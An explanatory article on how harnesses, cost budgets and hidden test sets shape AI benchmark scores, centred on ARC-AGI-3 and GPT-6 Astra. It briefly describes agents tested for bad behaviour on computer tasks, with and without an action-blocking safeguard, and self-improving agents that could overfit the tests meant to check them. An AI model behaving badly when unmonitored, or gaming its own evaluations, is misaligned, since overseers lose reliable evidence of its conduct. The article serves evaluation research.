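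Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster in the company's Provider Adapter harness than in the Standard harness. The best-scoring run cost less than its Standard counterpart, but both exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people did. It had expected people to remain more efficient, even than an AI that could solve the games. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as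 efficiently as a human.

### How 99.9% came to be compared with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% directly with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI said it had changed two settings to match real use better, and that the changes did "not specifically target ARC-AGI-3".

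The comparison spread quickly. The Next Web repeated it without mentioning the harnesses, an omission it later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Willison, by contrast, reported both of Astra's scores at launch.

A reader who commented within an hour of the launch quoted OpenAI's announcement as estimating that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" in the same harness as Astra. With that estimate, the comparison looks like this:

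| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 92-point difference between 7.8% and 99.9% combines a change of model with a change of harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds another 37. In the reverse order, the harness adds about 22 points and the model about 70. The model therefore accounts for 60% or 76% of the difference, depending on the order. There is no single correct split, because the better harness helped Astra more than it would have helped Sol.

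Astra plays much better than Sol in either comparison, so OpenAI could have shown a large improvement without mixing harnesses. The mixed comparison mainly exaggerated how far Sol, and perhaps Opus 5, trailed Astra.

The choice of reasoning level affected the published number too. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. The 99.9% came from the "high" setting. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that settings such as the harness and grading are often still changing in the final hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

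### A common interface or the company's own

ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also argues that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and summarise long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work this way. A test that removes those features may be a poor measure of how well the product performs. OpenAI also reports earlier cases of unexpectedly low scores on other public benchmarks, caused by a generic harness that discarded the model's reasoning.

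Both arguments have weaknesses. An identical interface doesn't put every model at the same disadvantage, because a model trained to write thorough notes will lose less when the harness discards everything else. On the other hand, customers use models in different ways. A business whose software switches between several companies' models may prefer a common interface, even if that means giving up some of each company's special features, and may find the Standard score more useful than a score from OpenAI's own setup.

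A company's own harness is also harder to inspect. ARC Prize can preserve Astra's private reasoning between requests but can't read it. Because OpenAI documents the features used, outsiders can check that a developer could turn them on, but they can't check exactly what information the model retains.

The Standard harness rewards training a model to keep compact, accurate notes. Astra, for example, invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. This skill could help with real work that continues over many sessions. But a developer could also train a model specifically for ARC's note-taking format, which would help customers much less.

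The Provider Adapter harness rewards better memory features, and customers can use those features immediately. With Astra's launch, OpenAI added an experimental option to Codex that lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier parts of the conversation. But the harness also gives companies less reason to make a model work well in anyone else's software.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them separately because they measure different things. Reporting both also keeps the benchmark useful for longer, since scores with the company-designed harness have almost no room left to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The December figures below come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), with GPT-6 Astra's September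 scores for comparison.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Between September and November, OpenAI's best score rose by 7.6 points in the Standard harness and by 0.1 in the Provider Adapter harness. The leading models have nearly equal Provider Adapter scores, but their Standard scores are clearly separated, with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in first place. Fable 5.2 also leads GPT-6.2 Astra in a ranking that combines many other tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This agreement is some evidence that the Standard harness measures more than skill at one style of note-taking.

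### Harnesses built for one benchmark

Outside teams can also build harnesses, and theirs have raised ARC-AGI-3 scores even more than OpenAI's two settings did. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan ahead. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

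Part of that score comes from a second attempt. Schema's developers first ran Sol at its second-highest reasoning level, then reran any game that scored below 80 at the highest level and kept the better result. As with selective publication, this rule would raise the average score through luck, even if the higher reasoning level made no difference. For example, a model with an equal chance of scoring 60 or 90 on a game would average 75 with one run per game, but 82.5 under this rule.

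A customer usually couldn't apply the rule either, because it depends on knowing the score. But one extra attempt at the weaker games is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 38% to 95%. A more important question is how well Schema works on games its developers couldn't see while building it. ARC Prize had not verified the 95% score.

Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia, according to TNW. That doesn't necessarily mean it scored 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions it took.

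ARC Prize itself tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code. In the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. These results aren't directly comparable with the human baseline, because the people didn't have a code interpreter or even a scratchpad.

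A good harness can also make a much weaker model competitive. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's Kaggle contest that ran an open model inside Codex on a single graphics card, without internet access. Each agent tested its ideas with short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, but on a different test, so the higher score doesn't show that the open model is better.

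The harness was only one reason for that result. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware, sped up its output and, in one selected entry, used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. As its title suggests, the paper attributes the result to the combination rather than to any single part.

Several of these teams improved the model's record of its own work. Alexis Fox and co-authors did too. Their method, which won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize, keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. The official harness's limited memory was probably a major obstacle for the earlier models, though the teams' other changes make it difficult to say how much it held them back.

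These methods will help customers to different degrees. A searchable history could help an agent with almost any long job. Writing the rules as a program works well in ARC's games because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, but it may work less well in an office or on a website that changes. If an operator accepts any harness, submitters have equal reason to invest in both, because gains from either count equally toward the score.

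### Coding and computer work

Coding agents raise the same problem, since the harness controls which files the model reads, how it runs tests and when it stops. The 7-point difference between the two runs of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench is larger than many of the gaps between competing models. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, for example, Fable 5.1 led Astra 70 to 67, with Astra running in Codex. Such a ranking is useful to someone choosing between complete coding products, but it is weaker evidence about the models because another harness might reverse a gap of that size.

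Companies often update a model and its harness together, which makes their effects harder to separate. When OpenAI released Astra, it also changed Codex to make computer use faster. It reported that tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark finished 1.9 times as fast as with Sol, but that figure includes the effects of both the new model and the new software. Customers who use Astra in another company's agent may get only part of the improvement.

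Safety scores can depend on the harness too. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions. The table gives the scores on this internal benchmark, where lower is better.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

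Astra's score is 19.6 points better than Sol's without the safeguard, but the difference is 2.5 points with it. The scores without the safeguard are better evidence of how the models behave, while the scores with it are more relevant to customers who leave it on. A company that published only the scores with the safeguard could make a less careful model look almost as safe as a better one.

The computers that run a test can also affect the score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, if ten of the 330 trials fail only because a machine runs out of memory or a connection drops, the score falls by 3 points. That could reverse the order of Astra and Fable 5.1, which are 2.1 points apart in OpenAI's launch table. Fixed hardware and time limits make runs easier to compare, but they don't prevent such faults. An operator can reduce the problem by rerunning trials with a confirmed technical fault, as long as it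 applies the same rule to every submitter and doesn't rerun ordinary failures.

Submitters who supply their own harness can also use it to cheat, and some Terminal-Bench entries have used altered harnesses. Operators therefore need to see the code and the full record of each run, even when they are willing to rank complete products.

### Several models behind one name

Some services don't rely on one model. A router sends each request to whichever of several models it expects to do best, and the customer may see only the service's name. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding and maths tasks, and two models have opposite strengths:

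| System | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Router that always chooses correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The router leads by 20 points, although it can't solve any task that both models fail. Even if it sent 10% of the tasks to the wrong model, it would score 86%.

Buyers want good results and may not care how many models produce them, which is an argument for ranking the router beside the models. The distinction between a router and a model is also not always clear, because Astra's 99.9% already depends on software that manages its memory, and an operator who tests a system through a company's API can't see whether one model or several produced the answers.

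One argument against listing routers on a leaderboard is that many people read it as a comparison of the companies that build models, while a router's score can rise simply because a supplier releases a better model. A router may also work better on a benchmark than for customers, because benchmark tasks often belong to a few recognisable types, while a real request may combine several. If the owner changes the router's models, an old score may no longer describe what customers get.

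Listing routers in the same table under a clear label would serve buyers without hiding the difference. The operator could require the owner to name the models behind the service, then publish the score of the best one in the same harness. In the example, the best single model scores 70%, so the router adds 20 points. The label should also cover combinations such as Schema's best entry, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 first and then tried Fable 5 on the games where Opus did badly. That entry scored about 99% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Schema's developers named both models, but they used the scores to decide when to switch, so the result doesn't show how well a router would have chosen in advance.

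## What cost budgets select for

A cost budget limits the money, computing time or hardware that a scored run may use. Without one, a ranking partly measures how much each submitter was willing to spend. For example, Schema's developers raised their score on ARC-AGI-3 partly by rerunning games with weak scores at a higher reasoning level, which any submitter can pay to do.

### What money buys without a cap

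If a benchmark sets no cost limit, a submitter can let a model reason for longer, or have it try each task many times and submit the most common answer. Suppose each try costs $1 and a question has only two plausible answers. The table shows how often the most common answer is right when a single try succeeds 60% or 40% of the time.

| Tries | Cost | Easier question (60%) | Harder question (40%) |
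|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | $5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | $25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | $101 | 98% | 2% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, the extra spending would achieve nothing. But when a try can go wrong in thousands of ways, as in ARC's grid puzzles, wrong answers rarely match. The right answer can then win the vote with far fewer than half of the tries, and more tries usually raise the score.

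Longer reasoning can be just as expensive. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The start-up Poetiq built a harness that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles, from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

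Few customers would pay 38 times as much for that improvement, but on a leaderboard with no cost cap, a submitter has reason to pay for any gain that costs less than the higher rank is worth.

### The price of the o3 preview

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, reported that the preview scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year, so most of the advance came at the cheaper setting. The extra computing added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 for each doubling.

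The expensive version of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. If each attempt cost about the same, the cheaper version made about six.

Published costs for these runs differ. At launch, Willison (2024) reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 at the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives $17 to $20 and 33 million tokens per puzzle. That would be about 60 cents per million tokens, a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for its earlier model o1, so the 33 million tokens must be the total for the 100 semi-private puzzles. Each puzzle would then use 330,000 tokens, which cost about $20 at o1's price of $60 per million.

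ARC Prize gave no cost for the expensive version at launch because OpenAI had not set a price. Later estimates used the prices of other models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* now uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. Another estimate, described in a note on ARC Prize's leaderboard, used the price of o1-pro, $600 per million. The difference between these prices would explain why estimates rose sharply in 2025 before falling.

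| Price used | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle at 75.7% | Cost per puzzle at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,500 |

The preview did the same work in every row. The expensive run on 100 puzzles comes to $340,000 at the o1 price and $450,000 at the o3-pro price, in line with the estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars that Eriksson and colleagues cite. After these results, ARC Prize required every reported score to come with a measure of efficiency, such as cost.

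### Twelve hours on four graphics cards

ARC Prize's annual contest on Kaggle has a much tighter limit. In 2025 each entry had to solve 240 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards, without internet access, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). That allows three minutes per puzzle if the machine works on one at a time.

ARC Prize has described the limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or $0.42 each, but it reported the 2025 winner's cost as $0.20 per puzzle. The figures agree if the $50 covers the whole run, which includes 120 semi-private puzzles for the running leaderboard and 120 private ones for the final result. The $0.20 is probably the full allowance divided by 240, not the winner's measured spending.

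The winner among 1,455 teams, NVARC, scored 24%. It trained a small model on synthetic puzzles before the contest, then trained it again during the run on the examples in each test puzzle. The ARChitects (2025), who came second, sped up a version of their system by having it guess 16 to 32 tokens at a time, so that it could consider more candidate answers.

Faisal reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. The machine and the time limit were the same as in 2025, so the whole rise came from better models and use of the hardware. One entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

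In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) give some idea of how much each contributed. They made 189 scored runs with three open models. An improved version of NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33%, the newer Qwen3.8-27B reached 44%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 57%. Frieder scored 87% with Flash-Next on the same hardware. Better open models were therefore necessary but far from sufficient, since two teams using the same model finished 30 points apart.

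### Where the effort went

Flash-Next was far too big for the contest machine, whose four cards had a total of 96 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 352 gigabytes by Frieder's count of 176 billion parameters, or 250 by Nguyen and Trinh's count of 125 billion. It also needed memory for the text each agent had read and written so far, and both teams wanted to run many agents at once.

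| Technique | What it does | Value outside the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Removes "experts", the parts of the model that handle particular kinds of input | Doubtful, because other work may need them |
| Three-bit weights | Stores most of the model in less than a fifth of the space | High for people who run models on their own machines |
| Faster decoding | A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together | High, though less on unfamiliar text |
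| Memory management | Moves old history to ordinary memory and avoids rereading it after each tool call | High for almost any long job |

Pruning is the technique most likely to be benchmark-specific tuning. Nguyen and Trinh cut each layer from 512 experts to 384, which increased the text the machine could hold from 0.55 million tokens to 1.39 million. They later cut it to 296, partly by counting which experts the model used on ARC puzzles. The experts they would have kept for coding differed substantially from those the model used most on ARC. Removing an expert that only helps with French poetry, for example, doesn't hurt a contest entry, but it might hurt a general user.

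Three-bit weights carry a similar risk, since rounding may damage some abilities more than others. Frieder reduced the damage by training the compressed model to imitate the original. Anyone can use the same method, but they would have to test the compressed model on their own tasks, because a puzzle score doesn't measure what the model has lost elsewhere.

Faster decoding is safer because the large model still checks every token the drafting model proposes. But Frieder trained the drafting model on records of the agents' work, so its guesses will probably be less accurate in an office than in the contest.

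The time limit also made scheduling important. Qwen3.8-27B could produce about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 per grid. The rules allow two answers per grid, but there was only time for one long attempt at each. In offline tests with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt, about half of the attempts reached the limit before finishing. Only 8% of those were right, compared with 42% or more of the attempts that finished, although the hardest puzzles also tend to take longest. Raising the limit to 88,000 lowered the contest score from 27% to 19% because the system ran out of time before reaching some of the puzzles.

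Nguyen and Trinh then gave every grid a long first attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program to check its answers. These changes and some extra training raised the score from 27% to 44%. ARC Prize had measured 42% for the original model with no time limit, at $0.45 per task, so much of the team's effort went into recovering points lost to the time limit. Ordinary customers rarely face a shared 12-hour deadline, so they would gain less from the scheduling than from the checking program.

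A tight limit also rewards methods that run fast enough to be added to another system. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver with no neural network that scored 13% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 each and processed all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.5%. Nguyen and Trinh got an average of 29.0% from NVARC's released model alone, and found that repeated runs of the same system typically vary by about 2 points, so one run is weak evidence that the combination is better.

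ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires entrants to publish their code to receive a prize. The cost limit gives teams a reason to make large models run on modest hardware, but the publication rule probably helps outside users just as much, because it lets them use the results.

### Plotting scores against costs

Instead of imposing a limit, an operator can plot each system's score against its cost. The systems worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These are results on ARC-AGI-2 from late 2025, as reported by ARC Prize (2025):

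| System | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | $0.20 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.81 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.20 | 37.6% |
| Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro | $31 | 54% |
| Poetiq's harness with Opus 4.5 | about $60 | similar to the Gemini version |

Poetiq's Opus version is off the frontier if it scored no higher than the Gemini version, which cost half as much. The other four are on it, since each scores higher than the cheaper one above it.

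The frontier can move quickly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. Opus 4.5 was no longer on the frontier, because GPT-5.2 scored higher and cost less. Poetiq's Gemini version stayed on the frontier, but its lead had shrunk to about one point, and it cost 16 times as much as GPT-5.2.

To choose between systems on the frontier, a buyer also needs to know what a correct answer is worth. If wrong answers do no harm, the average gain per task is

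gain = value of a correct answer × accuracy − cost.

With these numbers, NVARC is the best choice if a correct answer is worth less than about $5.90, and GPT-5.2 is the best choice above that. Poetiq's harness becomes worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth about $2,600. Gemini 3 Pro is on the frontier but is not the best choice at any value. A submitter can therefore advertise a system as being on the frontier even though no buyer of this kind should choose it.

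The comparison is also less exact than it looks on the plot. NVARC's score comes from the private puzzles, while the commercial models' scores come from the semi-private ones. NVARC's cost is based on renting hardware, but the commercial models' costs include the seller's profit.

### Agents that cost more without doing better

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for measuring costs in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They compared elaborate coding agents with simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. One alternative just called the model again whenever its program failed the example tests. The simple methods were about as accurate as the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. Researchers who reported only accuracy had no reason to notice this difference in cost.

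The same group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports each agent's cost beside its accuracy. For a 2025 paper, they ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts in total for about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons, so a developer who chose the highest setting would often have paid more for lower accuracy.

More reasoning doesn't always cost more. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness with OpenAI's memory features, the run cost $17,332 at maximum reasoning effort and $23,457 with reasoning turned off. In the Standard harness, it cost $26,098 at maximum effort and $49,791 with reasoning off. A model that reasons less before each move may make more moves, and it has to reread the record of the game each time. An operator can therefore control spending more reliably by limiting the total cost of a run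 than by limiting the amount of reasoning.

### What the bill includes

ARC Prize calculates costs from the retail price of tokens, which is sensible for buyers because it is what they would pay. But companies set their own prices, so a company could lower its model's cost on the plot by cutting the price, without any technical improvement. Under a limit in dollars, halving the price also lets the model use twice as many tokens. Price cuts don't affect Kaggle's limit on hardware and time, but that limit excludes models available only over the internet.

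Training costs are usually left out. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions put no limit on what anyone spends on training a model before the run, and Kaggle teams also train their models in advance, as McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, explains. This encourages submitters to move work from the run to the months before it. If

full cost per task = running cost + training cost / number of tasks,

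then spending $480 on training for a contest with 240 puzzles adds $2 per puzzle, ten times the official cost of the 2025 winner. For a general model that answers billions of requests, the same training cost would be negligible. Leaving it out therefore flatters specialised contest entries much more than commercial products.

The 67 cents in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* covers both training the model and producing its answers. The small model learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. A plot that leaves out training costs does not reflect how cheap such a system is to build.

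Experiments cost money too. At $50 each, Nguyen and Trinh's 189 scored runs would come to about $9,500, but the official cost of their best entry covers only one run. A cost limit on each run doesn't remove the advantage of teams that can afford more experiments.

Even the human comparison depends on which costs are counted. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the first figure is about 19,000 times the second. Pay is the fairer comparison with a retail price, since nobody can hire a person for the cost of powering their brain.

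### The $10,000 cap

Under ARC Prize's testing policy, no single semi-private run can cost more than $10,000. All 12 Astra runs that ARC Prize published in September 2026 exceeded that limit, ranging from $17,332 to $49,791 and totalling about $358,500.

ARC Prize has documented no exception to its cost cap. Its post about Astra gives the costs but doesn't mention the cap. The policy says that selection criteria may change at any time and that some older entries may not meet them, but neither statement covers new runs at up to five times the limit. ARC Prize kept the cap when it updated the policy to describe the two harnesses and link to the Astra results, so the policy isn't simply out of date. Six days after Astra's launch, the leaderboard page still said it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

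ARC Prize may have had a good reason for the exception. It may not have known what the runs would cost until they were under way, and an incomplete test of the strongest model so far would have been much less informative. But unfinished tasks count as wrong, so if ARC Prize had stopped each run at $10,000, Astra's best score in the Standard harness would have been about 24% instead of 62.7%, and its score with OpenAI's memory features would have been about 53% instead of 99.9%. These estimates assume that the spending was spread evenly over the games.

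Outside teams that want verification face the same $10,000 cap, so they have to use fewer attempts or a cheaper model, while ARC Prize scored OpenAI's model without applying the cap. ARC Prize could make the comparison fairer by marking every result that exceeded the cap and publishing the score each system had reached when its spending passed that amount.

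## Hidden test sets and how they wear out

Limits on attempts and spending achieve little if submitters can study the answers in advance. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' solutions. A hidden test set prevents this by withholding the tasks from submitters, so a high score is evidence of how well a system handles tasks it hasn't seen.

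Scores on a hidden test set become weaker evidence as the set is reused. Every score reveals a little about the answers. Testing a commercial model also means sending the tasks to the company's API, where the company could log them and later train on them. Even if no hidden task leaks, a model may have trained on so many similar tasks that the hidden ones are hardly new to it.

### How scores give answers away

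Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions. An entrant starts by guessing and gets 50 right. The entrant then changes one answer at a time, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. On average, the scores develop like this:

| Changes tried | Score on the hidden test | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 75% | 50% |
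| 100 | 100% | 50% |

This is adaptive overfitting, in which submitters base each attempt on what they learned about the test from earlier scores. It can inflate a score much more than selective publication, which only picks out a lucky result. For example, the best of 100 independent sets of guesses would score about 62%.

Developers can overfit by accident in much the same way, even though they don't usually edit single answers. A new prompt or training setting changes some answers more or less at random, so a developer who keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that help only on that test.

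*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. On a test with 4,000 questions, starting from 1,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 61%. On questions outside the test, the attacker would still be right only half the time.

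### The Ladder method

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The operator chooses a step, η, and applies this rule:

- If the new score beats the last reported score by more than η, report the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, repeat the last reported score.

With a step of 5 points, the entrant who changes one answer at a time sees "50%" after every attempt and can't tell which changes helped. Changing many answers at once may raise the score by luck, but each success makes the next one harder. With a step of 2 points, the reported score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries someone submits.

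If k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, the worst errors grow roughly like this:

ordinary leaderboard: √(k / n)

Ladder: (log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies the first expression by about 32 and the second by about 1.26. But the Ladder makes the leaderboard less precise, because it does not show real improvements smaller than the step.

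Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically from the variation between two submissions. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the method does little harm to an honest ranking. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from their simulated attack, in which the Ladder's scores were inflated no more than the best of many random entries would be by luck.

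Small tests are harder to protect. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when there is little test data. The automatic step is also larger on small tests. If a test has 120 tasks and two versions of a system differ on a fifth of them, the step is about 4 points, so a developer wouldn't see a real gain of 3 points.

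Detailed feedback can also wear out a test set faster. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score several criteria and track the best result under every possible weighting of them. Over part of the range it analyses, the test data needed to withstand repeated submissions grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper also reports simple attacks on saved results from four language-model benchmarks, and concludes that a benchmark that responds mainly to clear improvements protects its test set less than researchers had thought.

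An entrant can also get round the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so someone with 30 accounts could force the operator to use about 30 times as much.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

In the best-known case of this kind, a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 submissions to ImageNet's test server between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, according to ImageNet (2015). The rules allowed two a week, or about 48 over that period. In March the team sent more than 40 in five days.

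The leading companies' error rates were fractions of a percentage point apart. AIwire (2015) reports 4.94% for Microsoft and 4.8% for Google in February, and 4.58% for Baidu in May. On a test of 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good, unrelated entries would therefore look about 0.18 points better than it really was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google.

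Baidu's entries were probably similar to one another, which would reduce the effect of luck. But the organisers pointed out that the team could use each result to decide what to try next. Baidu's error rate had fallen by 1.4 points from the 5.98% it reported earlier. That fall is much too large to be luck of this kind, so the system had probably improved a lot, even if its lead over Google was doubtful.

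The organisers said Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit for 12 months. Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu fired the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

A weekly submission limit works only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same team. Blum and Hardt suggest a version of the Ladder that avoids this problem by protecting each place on the leaderboard instead of each team's best score. A new entry then has to clear the same thresholds whichever account it comes from.

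### Why many Kaggle contests held up

In most contests, overfitting seems to have done much less damage than the theory allows. Kaggle splits its test data into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores during the contest, but their private scores decide the final ranking. An entry that succeeded by overfitting should do noticeably worse on the private part.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. The two scores followed each other closely in 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the other, the organisers had not split the data at random. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions, but it also had about 249,000 public test examples.

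Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the researchers looked separately at the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest of these contests. In two, the public and private scores differed by about 1 point, but only one of those differences was in the direction overfitting would produce. Differences between the scores were still more common than chance would predict, so mild overfitting may have occurred. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of the platform's history, also finds that public and private scores move together, with some exceptions.

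Image benchmarks show a similar pattern. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts that researchers built new test sets and found that models scored lower on them than on the originals, but that improvements on the originals mostly carried over. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements in score are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

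This is good evidence about large tests, but many AI benchmarks are small. Several of the contests where the two scores differed widely had very little test data. One had only 90 public examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, whereas ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets have 120 tasks each. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 Kaggle contest on that benchmark attracted 15,154 entries. The organisers decided the prizes on separate tasks, so overfitting to the running leaderboard could mislead entrants but wouldn't win them the contest.

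AI agents may also make repeated testing more of a problem, because they can try changes far faster than people. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method similar to the Ladder but stricter, for agents that rewrite their own prompts or harnesses. The agent learns only whether the test accepted or rejected a change, not the score.

### ARC Prize's three tiers

ARC Prize has public, semi-private and private tasks. It uses the private tasks, which only a few trusted parties can see, to decide its Kaggle contest. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private and 55 private games.

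When ARC Prize tests a company's model, the company must agree to zero data retention, meaning it doesn't keep the tasks after the test. ARC Prize acknowledges that some information may still leak over time, so it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

The agreements can affect a score. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that OpenAI's zero-retention mode disabled tool calls. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land suggests that the score may also have dropped because the semi-private tasks were less familiar to the system and OpenAI's API was unreliable during the official run.

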